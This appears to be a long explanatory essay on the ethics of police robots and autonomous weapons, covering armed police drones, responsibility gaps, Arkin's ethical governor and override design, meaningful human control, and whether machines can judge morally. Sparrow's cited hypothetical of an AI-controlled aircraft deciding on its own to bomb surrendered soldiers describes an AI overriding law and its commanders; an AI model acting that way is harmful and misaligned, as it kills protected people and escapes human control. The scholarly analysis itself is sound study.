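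Six years later, San Francisco approved a policy allowing police to use robots for deadly force, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*. The law professor Ashley Deeks, interviewed for the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, called the phrase "killer robots" a little misleading, because officers would operate the robots, which could not select anyone to attack. The city revoked its approval in December 2022 after a public backlash, according to *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023). Police in nearby Oakland had also asked for permission to use armed robots but dropped the request.

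The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, notes that San Francisco's reversal banned only deadly force by robots. The group wants such bans to cover rubber bullets, pepper spray, Tasers and deliberate collisions too.

### Armed and unarmed police drones in 2025 and 2026

Police have since used a drone in a way that comes close to Asaro's ideal. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, released a video of an officer flying a drone into a cluttered house where a man with a knife was hiding. After the man did not respond to negotiators, the drone pulled the knife out of his hand with a powerful magnet, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Robot Police Officers*. Isaacs and colleagues mention a similar case from 2016, in which sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.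 These successes are encouraging, but the man in Sacramento was in the corner of a garage, and a magnet might well miss someone who was running or stabbing.

Other companies want drones that use force. EFF reported in June 2026 that Campus Guardian Angel would run trials in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The company's drones are meant to distract an attacker, crash into him or fire irritants at him. EFF objects that the public demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shoots at a small moving drone may hit the children fleeing behind it. Using a safe dose of irritant would not prevent those deaths, because the bullets would come from the attacker's gun. A proper test would measure where people fire when a drone flies at them.

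American law does little to control such weapons. Guariglia (2026) writes in EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that North Dakota has explicitly allowed police drones with "less than lethal" weapons since 2015. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes state bills that differ in whom they cover. New York's would apply to civilians, a Massachusetts bill would exempt police bomb squads, and Montana's would cover local police too. The National Police Association, which campaigns for the police, supports a 2025 federal bill to trial "de-escalation" drones.

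Where no law covers arming drones, manufacturers decide whether to allow it. Adam Bry, the chief executive of Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its products. He was answering a question about soldiers, but EFF takes his answer as a warning about police customers too. Police also have a growing number of drones that could be armed. TechSpot reports that by February 2026 over 1,000 American public safety agencies had permission to send drones to emergencies.

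The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on arming police robots until researchers know more about the effects. It would forbid lethal and less lethal weapons, any use likely to injure someone, and using a robot to threaten people. Another rule would stop robots from deliberately touching people without consent, except in search and rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. Read literally, the proposal might also forbid the manoeuvre in Sacramento, since pulling a knife out of a man's hand could easily cut him. An exception for disarming people would preserve the most promising use, but police would have to show that they had not used it to justify other kinds of force.

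### Holding back longer, or using force more often

The main argument for police robots is that a machine has no life to defend. American courts ask whether an officer's use of force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, and they make allowance for officers who must decide in seconds while fearing for their lives. Joh asks whether the law should allow a robot less latitude, since it feels no fear. Asaro goes further, arguing that a robot has no right of self-defence because an attacker can only damage it. By this argument, if a man swings a bat at a robot and nobody else is in danger, the robot should let him break it rather than use serious force.

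Arkin makes the same point about robots and soldiers. It may be stronger for policing, where officers often justify shootings by the danger to themselves. It also applies to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator can wait to see whether a person is holding a gun or a telephone. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, add that robots could reduce misconduct by making face-to-face encounters between police and the public less frequent. But a robot also lacks the feelings that make people hold back. Johnson and Axinn, cited by Royakkers and Orbons, replied to Arkin that a machine without emotions has none of the regard for people expected of a healthy human being.

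The opposing worry is that police will use force more often if it becomes safer. The Policing Project reports the concern that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. In 2022 EFF warned of "mission creep", in which police start using equipment meant for extreme situations in everyday ones. Asaro raised the same concern after Dallas, in Stanford CIS's *The ethics of a police robot bomb*.

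A safer weapon could kill as many people if it is used much more often. Suppose police in one city shoot ten people a year and kill five of them. They replace the gun with a robot's weapon that kills one person in every 1,000 uses. If they use it only in those ten cases a year, they can expect one death in a century. If they start using it on anyone who ignores an order, and reach 5,000 uses a year, they can expect five deaths a year again, and thousands of people who would previously have been unharmed will suffer pain or injury.

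Similarly, a commander whose drone only stalls vehicle engines might lower the certainty required to use it from 0.95 to 0.70, because each mistake matters less. The drone might then strand hundreds of families on the road within range of enemy guns.

There is little evidence for either prediction, because police have seldom used robots to apply force. The Policing Project notes that when it drew up its proposal, American police had not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas. This counts against the idea that one killing would quickly make the practice routine, although the backlash in San Francisco may partly explain why there were no more. Less lethal weapons are more likely to spread, since officials can approve them without appearing to approve killing.

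A police force could keep most of the benefit by letting a robot use its weapon only where the law would already permit an officer to fire a gun. The weapon would then replace shootings and could not become a routine way of enforcing orders. This rule would be too strict for a magnet, which does much less harm than a Taser, so the police would need a separate limit for each device. They would also have to record every use, including threats and failed attempts, because more frequent use could cancel out the reduction in harm per use.

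## Keeping people in control of the weapon and answerable for it

When a police officer steers a robot by remote control and it kills someone, a court can question the officer. It is less clear who should answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The commander did not choose the victim, the programmers were far away, and punishing a machine seems pointless. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful killing that nobody can fairly be blamed for.

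### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has reasons for the attack, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and no sensor failure or confused order is involved. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that there would be nobody to try for the machine's attack.

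1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least respect that people owe an enemy, since killing without anyone answering for it treats the dead like vermin. Courts also cannot punish war crimes if they can never identify a culprit.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
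3. The commander is not responsible either. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, orders influence the choice without determining it, and it is unfair to punish people for decisions they did not control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave people feeling they had done a serious wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.
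5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Whether anyone is responsible for a weapon's actions depends largely on how autonomous it is. Sparrow concedes that a commander who launches a merely unpredictable weapon may still be responsible, as with long-range artillery. His argument concerns machines that act on their own beliefs and goals. He compares them with child soldiers, who are too independent for anyone to fully control but too immature to blame. A drone that fires when a camera image matches a stored profile of a truck is much closer to the artillery shell. His argument therefore does not show that nobody would be responsible for the drone above the road, although it would become stronger if later weapons set their own goals.

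### Controlling a risk without controlling each strike

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
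- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose the commander orders the drone to attack troop trucks on the road, and it destroys a family's truck. The commander did not control that outcome, because with slightly different traffic or light the drone might have hit another truck or none, but did control whether any trucks were put at risk. Himmelreich calls that risk a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that control over it is enough to make the commander answerable, meaning that the commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise.

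Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer is plainly responsible for the death, despite not controlling which captive dies. The killer also has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case without them. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue of a climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for taking the risk, and also deserves blame if the order was reckless or negligent.

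This reply refutes the claim that commanders have no relevant control, but it sets a low standard for control. Once launched, the drone will either hit some truck or hit none, whatever its software, so controlling this outcome just means controlling the launch. A commander would have the same control over a drone that fired at random. With this definition, we can tell who must answer for a launch, but not whether the weapon was fit to launch.

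It also falls short of what Sparrow thinks the victims' relatives deserve, which includes knowing why the victims died. The commander could explain why he accepted a risk to families, but not why the drone fired at this truck. Himmelreich accepts this and denies that the commander is responsible for the particular strike.

Blame also depends on what the commander knew. Himmelreich expects armed forces to test these weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. A commander who knew that about a third of the trucks cleared for attack were carrying families could hardly call their deaths unforeseeable. If nobody had told the commander, the blame would shift towards whoever withheld the figure or failed to measure it.

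Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the whole chain of command shares responsibility. For a drone deployed on roads that civilians use, this could include the staff officer who set the certainty threshold and the general who approved the deployment. This fits how armies make decisions, but each officer could blame the others unless somebody records who decided what.

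### What the operator accepts before a mission

Arkin answers Sparrow with software that makes people accept responsibility explicitly. The software, which Arkin and colleagues call the responsibility advisor, takes the operator through five steps before a mission.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can rehearse it in simulation.
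3. The screen shows, one at a time, every obligation that could make the robot fire. Each comes with a plain explanation, followed by news reports of relevant cases and the laws that apply. The operator must accept all of them to continue.
4. The screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

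The explanations must cover how the force has established military necessity and how the robot will identify targets and determine a proportionate response. The mission's rules must also define the kill zones and types of target in advance. In a chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin argues that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" because the robot may use lethal force only in support of its assigned mission.

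The operator reads a justification for each obligation but does not have to write one. In the prototype, the operator accepts an obligation by clicking a "next" box. People who see many such screens may soon click without reading, as Friedman's team found with requests for consent to cookies. Asking operators to explain in a sentence why the mission needs each obligation would take longer but would be harder to do by rote.

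More seriously, Arkin and colleagues don't require the screens to show the recognition software's error rate. An operator could accept the obligation to attack troop trucks without learning how many family trucks the drone would attack by mistake. Typing a name would then make the operator easier to blame without giving them any more control, which is the unfairness that worries Sparrow.

The team built only the pre-mission part of the advisor. To test it, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and set up two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery, and the other came from a video in which a helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb and is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. Experiments were still under way to test whether reading the rules makes operators more likely to follow them.

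### How an operator can overrule the governor

The design also lets operators overrule the governor during a mission. To make the robot fire when a rule forbids it, two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message. The screen lists and explains every constraint the attack would break, and the operator ticks them off one by one. The software then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. This reporting is probably the part of the design that armed forces would be least willing to accept.

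One person can stop an attack, and no explanation is needed first. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser not to let people force an attack at all, so that the robot can err only by not firing.

They define the effect of an override with a logical function called "exclusive OR", which reverses whatever the governor has decided.

| Governor's decision | Does the operator override it? | Result |
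|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

An emergency stop that works by reversing the governor's decision is risky. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck and the operator overrides it. A car full of children then pulls out, and the governor's decision changes to "do not fire". If the override is still in force, it reverses the new decision and permits the weapon to fire. The two-key rule should prevent this, but only if the software checks for both keys again whenever the governor's decision changes. A separate stop command that always blocks the weapon would be safer.

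### Tracking and tracing

A typed name shows who accepted responsibility for a strike, but not whether that person had any real influence over it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, set out two premises behind the demand for meaningful human control. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

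In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn this idea into two requirements for designers. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the weapon and the people who design and use it.

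The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. The "tracing" condition requires at least one of these people both to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

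Tracking requires more than correct results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It succeeded by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Suppose the drone above the road destroys a truck full of enemy soldiers, as its commander intended. In the software's training images, most troop trucks were muddy and most family trucks were clean, so it has learned to detect mud. The table shows how both conditions apply to this strike.

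| Condition | Question about the strike | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Would the drone have held fire if the same muddy truck had carried a family? | No |
| Tracking human reasons | Would it have held fire if the soldiers had surrendered, which would have given the commander a reason to spare them? | No, because it only detects mud |
| Tracing: understanding | Who knows what the software really detects? | An engineer who examined the training images |
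| Tracing: responsibility | Who expects to answer for the strike? | The commander, who believes the software recognises soldiers |

The drone hit a lawful target, but the strike fails both conditions. The engineer assumed that the commander would judge when the drone was safe to use, and the commander trusted the software. If the next muddy truck carries a family, nobody will have both understood the danger and felt responsible for it. These ordinary assumptions create a responsibility gap even though the drone has no goals of its own.

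The engineers could retrain the software on clean troop trucks and muddy family trucks, and teach commanders where it still fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also recommend changing the surroundings, as a city might by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. An army could use the drone only on roads closed to civilians.

A weapon can meet both conditions and still be unlawful. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it, so it is under meaningful human control even though it is unlawful and the commander is guilty. Designers also have to decide whose reasons are relevant, which raises the same dispute over whose values count as in any other value-sensitive design.

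### Joining military planning to engineering

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines these design conditions with an account of how armed forces plan attacks. It illustrates the planning level with Merel Ekelhof's example of an air strike on a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, an aim point and a weather forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The mission then has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

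Like the F-16 pilots in Ekelhof's analysis, the pilot does little more than fly within range and authorise the release. The pilot relies on experts to have approved the target beforehand and on the aircraft's systems to do the rest. The pilot cannot see the compound through the cloud and may need troops on the ground to find out what the bombs hit.

Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacks meaningful control and that people should look for it in the military organisation as a whole. An autonomous aircraft in the pilot's place would still operate within a plan made by other people, so it would never be "fully" autonomous in the sense of setting its own purposes. Designers add control that planning cannot provide, for example by making the software respond to the right features of a target. He argues that if people have control through both planning and design, "full" autonomy in the technical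 sense is not a problem. He says he is not advocating the development of such weapons.

His argument works best for targets like the compound, which people identified before the mission. For targets on the road, planners approve only a category of truck, and the drone's software has to make the identification that experts made for the compound. The briefing also can't include an estimate of the civilian harm from hitting a truck nobody has seen yet. Umbrello acknowledges that briefings are less detailed when targets emerge during a mission. The safety of a drone like this would depend almost entirely on the design level.

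The pilot's lack of control also doesn't show that this is acceptable. A critic could reply that current air strikes already give pilots too little control, and that armies should give pilots more information before considering replacing them.

Weapons that keep learning are harder to control at either level. Umbrello and van de Poel warn, in work included in Umbrello's doctoral thesis, that such systems can lose the values their designers built in. They propose monitoring a system throughout its life and redesigning it if necessary.

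### Limits on area, time and type of target

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that people can control a weapon even if they cannot contact it after launch. He objects that some definitions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise", because they require supervision that a fully autonomous weapon by definition lacks. Commanders can set limits beforehand and tie every deployment to a particular human decision. A weapon used this way is "will-extending" because it carries out their intentions, unlike a "will-offloading" weapon, to which they would hand over the decision itself.

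He also rejects the tracking condition, with the example of an office thermostat. A colleague who gets ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, which gives the owner a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the owner forgets. The thermostat does not respond to this reason, yet Wood says it is still under the owner's control and the owner is at fault. This is a good objection if the purpose of control is to determine whom to blame. But tracking is more useful for preventing harm, because it reveals the faulty truck recognition before anyone dies.

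Limiting how long a drone operates reduces the number of civilian trucks it wrongly clears for attack, but not their share of all the trucks it clears. In the earlier calculation, 100 troop trucks and 900 family trucks used the road, and the software wrongly cleared 45 family trucks. If that traffic is spread evenly over 24 hours, a drone that shuts down after 20 minutes will meet about a dozen family trucks and wrongly clear fewer than one on average. But it will also meet fewer troop trucks, so about a third of the trucks it clears will still be carrying families. Reducing that share requires a different kind of limit, such as an area limit that confines the drone to a road closed to civilians or a target limit that allows it to attack only tanks.

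Narrow limits also strengthen Himmelreich's reply, because they let the commander control the size of the risk as well as whether to take it. The limits work less well if circumstances change after launch, for example if families break through a barrier onto the closed road.

Wood assumes that the people using these weapons are trying to obey the law, since no rule will restrain those who are not. But even well-meaning commanders may set limits too wide when they are short of weapons or time. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose stricter human control as the default because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave. The army would then have to justify loosening control over the drone, even if critics had not proved it dangerous.

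### Can people keep up with the machine?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control over weapons that use AI, even with a person in the targeting process. Operators short of time are especially prone to automation bias, the uncritical trust in software that Cummings warned about. They might learn a system's weaknesses from experience, but engineers keep updating the software, so that knowledge may no longer apply.

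Learned software can also have biases that its users can't see. An operator may know a human commander well enough to challenge a prejudiced order, but may not know that a recognition system works less well on people with darker skin.

Speed makes careful checking even harder. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let vehicle crews identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. Software would list objects of interest, and a person would choose among them. Schwarz argues that people in this position become components of the system, and that soldiers may gradually lose their skill in moral judgment.

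Sparrow expected the same pressures to lead militaries to remove the human operator altogether. Combat may become too fast for human decisions, and enemies can jam the link to the operator. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to follow.

Schwarz's objection is strong against relying on a person's approval in the final seconds. An army that gives an operator two seconds to approve each strike would satisfy the preference for human approval found in several surveys but protect few civilians. The objection is weaker against limits set before launch, because planners may have days to choose an area and test the software. Complexity is also a problem for planners, but testing can reduce it.

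Some of her evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She cites Verdiesen's survey as confirming that military personnel see autonomous weapons as having a mind, which she says obscures who can control them. But respondents were rating a drone in a story, and the survey did not involve observing anyone operating a weapon.

### US policy on human judgment

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. As Wood reports, it also requires the weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give clear feedback on their status and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

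The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, so a commander who sets suitable limits before launch could comply with it. The requirement that operators understand the weapon supports the tracing condition, but an operator could understand every control and status light on the console without knowing that the software detects mud.

Wood's paper, published online in November 2025, still cites the 2023 text as the department's policy. International vocabulary has meanwhile moved closer to the American wording. By 2025 the UN expert group was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood attributes to some states' view that "meaningful human control" had become too political. The United States was still reluctant to accept binding rules at the UN talks in November 2026. A directive offers less security than a treaty because the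 department that issued it can change it.

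## What each approach assumes about moral judgment

The ethical governor and value-sensitive design both rely on moral judgments that people make before a robot acts, but they assume different things about them. Some philosophers object that nobody can judge a case properly before it arises, and others argue that a robot should not kill people even if it always selects the right targets.

### The assumptions side by side

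| Question | Ethical governor | Value-sensitive design |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the moral standards come from? | The laws of war and the mission's orders already contain them | Affected people hold them, and designers can find out what they are |
| What form do they take? | Conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false | Values that designers can make consistent and turn into requirements |
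| When does someone settle the facts? | Perception software settles them before the governor applies a rule | Designers foresee the kinds of situation before they build the weapon |
| What happens when aims conflict? | The governor looks up the permitted harm in a table | Designers resolve the conflict or find a design that eases it |
| Who judges, and when? | Lawyers, programmers and commanders, before the mission | Designers and stakeholders, during development |

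Arkin's reliance on the law works best for prohibitions. Bombing a hospital ward is wrong on almost any moral view, and the law forbids it. But the law would generally let soldiers kill an enemy army cook an hour before a ceasefire, which many people would think wrong. If the mission's orders cover enemy soldiers, the governor permits the shot, because its design includes no moral reasons beyond those in the law and its orders. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that international law governs human decision-making, whereas machine-learning systems respond to countless features of their surroundings. The law's drafters could assume that readers could already recognize a plea for mercy.

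The governor also needs settled facts before it applies a rule. In the case of the riflemen facing a column of tanks, the facts can't be settled before the moral decision, because whoever programs how the riflemen are classified has already made that decision.

Value-sensitive design assumes that the values people state during a project will still fit the cases the weapon meets later. A refugee who accepts a certainty threshold in a meeting may reject it after seeing which trucks the drone attacks. Whose values designers should start from is also unclear. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) cites Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, in which the pope asks whose values and which view of the person "aligned" AI would reflect. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, draws on African traditions in which relationships make a person who they are. Designers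 who count each death separately might miss the loss that a village in such a tradition considers most important.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, gives a good defence of making moral judgments in advance. Programmers can work without the urgency of battle, have colleagues check for bias, and hear from interest groups with different views. A soldier who sees a truck come round a bend has none of these advantages, but can observe the actual situation, which people judging in advance could only imagine.

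### Can people write moral judgment down as rules?

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons. They wanted objections that better technology could never remove and that would not equally condemn useful machines such as driverless cars. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the first objection in three steps.

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
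2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues argue that programmers cannot give robots moral judgment, because programmers build robots by giving them step-by-step instructions and moral judgment is not codifiable. To be codifiable, it would have to be something people could write down as rules that anyone could apply without further judgment. To support the claim that it is not, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, following it mechanically will sometimes give an answer that seems wrong. Others hold that people already need moral judgment to apply a principle, so a programmer could not create judgment by supplying principles.

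Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgment requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions about cases until they agree. They think a programmed computer could have none of these. They accept that they may be mistaken, but if they are right, their argument applies to any future computer as well.

Jonathan Dancy's version of the second premise is particularism, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. If so, no list of features with fixed moral weights can be correct. Saving a friendly platoon normally counts in favour of a strike, but it counts against the strike if the platoon is on its way to massacre a village. A programmer could add an exception for platoons about to commit crimes, but then half the men may be planning to refuse the order, which calls for another exception. Particularists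 expect the need for exceptions never to end. Their opponents can reply that a single principle, such as protecting innocent people, explains all three verdicts.

The governor's formula is about as far from particularism as a program can be, since a single prohibition outweighs everything else. This would be a serious fault in a program meant to reproduce good judgment, but Arkin's aim is narrower. Very few of the attacks the governor permits should be wrongful, and it can reject many justified attacks to achieve this.

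An army could permit a weapon to attack only tanks in an empty desert. McDowell's point still applies, because a tank crew might be carrying wounded prisoners, but such cases would be rare. The argument shows that a weapon following rules will sometimes be wrong, but not how often, which commanders can affect by choosing where to use it.

Whether a robot could apply the law also depends on what law is. MacIntosh contrasts a "rote" conception, in which law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally, with a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. Even on the second conception, a machine could handle something like parking fines. A ban on firing outside the kill zone resembles a parking rule, but judging proportionality requires deliberation. MacIntosh adds that knowing what law is includes knowing that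 people should sometimes break it, and a robot could decide when to do so only if it could deliberate as a person does.

The argument also applies to value-sensitive design, because its requirements become rules once engineers build them into a weapon. A limit of one family truck in twenty is as mechanical as any of the governor's constraints. Consulting more people may produce a better limit, but that limit will not cover cases nobody imagined. The method can avoid the problem only when designers conclude that a person should keep the hard decisions, as with a drone that needs human approval for each strike.

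### Lawful behaviour without moral judgment

Many defenders of autonomous weapons accept that robots lack moral judgment but deny that they need it. On this view, a robot has to behave lawfully, which it can do without understanding the reasons for the law. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) requires autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war at least as well as human-controlled systems, such as piloted drones, do on average. It concludes that states have a duty to deploy weapons that meet this standard, because such weapons would spare soldiers lethal, psychological and moral risks.

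Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes about the facts, practical mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as reacting too late, and moral mistakes in the judgment itself. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the point with a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A faster machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would result in 15 more wrongful attacks.

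If a soldier makes 20 mistakes and a machine makes five, that is a good reason to prefer the machine, provided both figures come from similar conditions and the mistakes are about equally bad. But the soldier's mistakes might all be trucks at dusk that anyone could misjudge, while the machine's might include a crowded school bus in daylight, because its training images had no school buses.

MacIntosh points out that people don't expect any one person to master all of morality. A detective who gathers evidence doesn't need to know how to select a jury, as long as the justice system works well overall. Similarly, a drone would not have to decide whether the war is just. This division of labour suits value-sensitive design, which can give each decision to whichever person or component handles it best. Dividing the work this way leaves open whether a machine should select the person to kill.

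### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues think it should not, even if the machine never makes a mistake. Their second argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons. Augustine and later just war thinkers asked this of soldiers as well as rulers.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs and desires, or the ability to regard something as a reason.
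3. Artificial intelligence has neither.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it kills only lawful targets.
5. This is a strong moral reason against using such weapons, although other considerations can outweigh it.

The objection concerns life-or-death decisions, so it applies to driverless cars only in rare emergencies, such as when a car with failed brakes will hit either one pedestrian or several.

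Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers who obey the laws of war and kill only lawful targets. One is a racist who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by the harm he does to people. Even so, most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such men. Purves and colleagues think a robot is like the sociopath. They accept that recruiters cannot keep out every sociopath, but an army that sent large numbers of robots to fight would be choosing soldiers of this kind as a policy.

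The sociopath example supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the unease about him has other explanations. People expect a man who cares nothing for others to turn cruel when no officer is watching, and they also think he ought to care. Engineers can test a drone's behaviour with and without an officer present, and nobody thinks a drone ought to have feelings.

Real soldiers also kill for poor reasons, such as revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), a reply to Purves and colleagues, argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this argument, concern about reasons for acting is grounds for preferring soldiers only if the soldiers are ideal.

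Two of the original three have largely accepted this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that the objection "cuts both ways", and that whether it succeeds depends on why most soldiers actually kill. However, a machine without motives can still carry out someone else's. If Russian operators aimed drones at petrol stations, as Ukrainian officials say, the drones' lack of hatred did not protect anyone.

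Another reply is that the reasons that matter are those of the people who use the weapon. Nobody objects that a bullet has no reasons, because the person who fires it does. A commander who sends a drone to stop reinforcements has a reason that can justify killing the soldiers in the troop trucks. Purves and colleagues could answer that the commander had no reason to kill these particular soldiers, since the drone selected them. But an artillery officer who shells a wood full of enemy troops also has no reason to kill one of them rather than another.

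They concede that their argument raises a serious objection to a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary mine, because only the more advanced mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the advanced mine could still be preferable overall because it discriminates better. But it is hard to see why it is worse in any respect, since neither mine has reasons and the advanced one would spare a child who stepped on it.

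Value-sensitive design can support the reply about commanders. If designers record why they set each requirement, the people responsible will have reasons that apply to particular kinds of target and place, rather than just a general wish to stop the enemy. Someone who thinks that whatever selects the target must itself have reasons will still object.

### What language models change

Philosophical Disquisitions also objected that Purves and colleagues had overlooked machine learning, in which software infers principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. Language models have made this objection much stronger. A model can discuss whether to save a platoon on its way to commit a massacre, and can revise its answer if told that half the men plan to refuse the order, although no programmer wrote a rule about platoons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*,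 observes that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but leaves open whether they possess those concepts.

A defender of the codifiability argument could say that a trained model is still a program, and that its billions of numerical settings amount to a code. Moral judgment would then be codifiable to the extent that the model judges well, which puts the second premise in doubt. If only rules that people can read count as a code, the first premise is in doubt, because the model handles hard cases without such rules.

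A machine that discusses a written case well may not judge well when it controls a drone above a road. Somebody has already described the situation in the written case, and philosophers in McDowell's tradition think that much of moral skill lies in seeing which features of a situation matter. MacIntosh noted in 2016 that recognising signs of pain in a patient was harder to automate than diagnosing an illness from a list of symptoms. Machine perception has improved greatly since then, but a drone's judgment would still depend on how well it perceives the scene.

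Letting a model decide would also give up the governor's main attraction, which is that engineers can read and check its rules. An army could combine the two by letting a model block attacks that the written rules permit, but not approve any they forbid. This would catch some of the cases McDowell had in mind, and the model's worst error would be to block an attack wrongly.

Language models do not settle whether a machine can act for the right reasons. A model that recommends holding fire can output the right reason, such as that the targets are surrendering. But this does not prove that it made the recommendation for that reason, just as a soldier's report does not prove his motive. Purves and colleagues would add that a system without beliefs or desires cannot act for reasons at all.

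They also think that such states probably require consciousness, which Semler disputes. Most beliefs, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country, come without any accompanying feeling. People can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without the desire feeling like anything. Semler concludes that an entity without consciousness could act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. If so, a lack of feelings does not by itself mean that machines lack reasons. But this conclusion is about what minds require, and it does not depend on whether language models have discussed moral problems.

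### A defence based on fair risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of lethal robots without assuming that robots can judge or have reasons. Unlike Arkin, they don't rely on the total number of lives saved. Under just war theory, benefiting other people is not enough to override a person's rights, so they ask whether using robots would distribute risk fairly.

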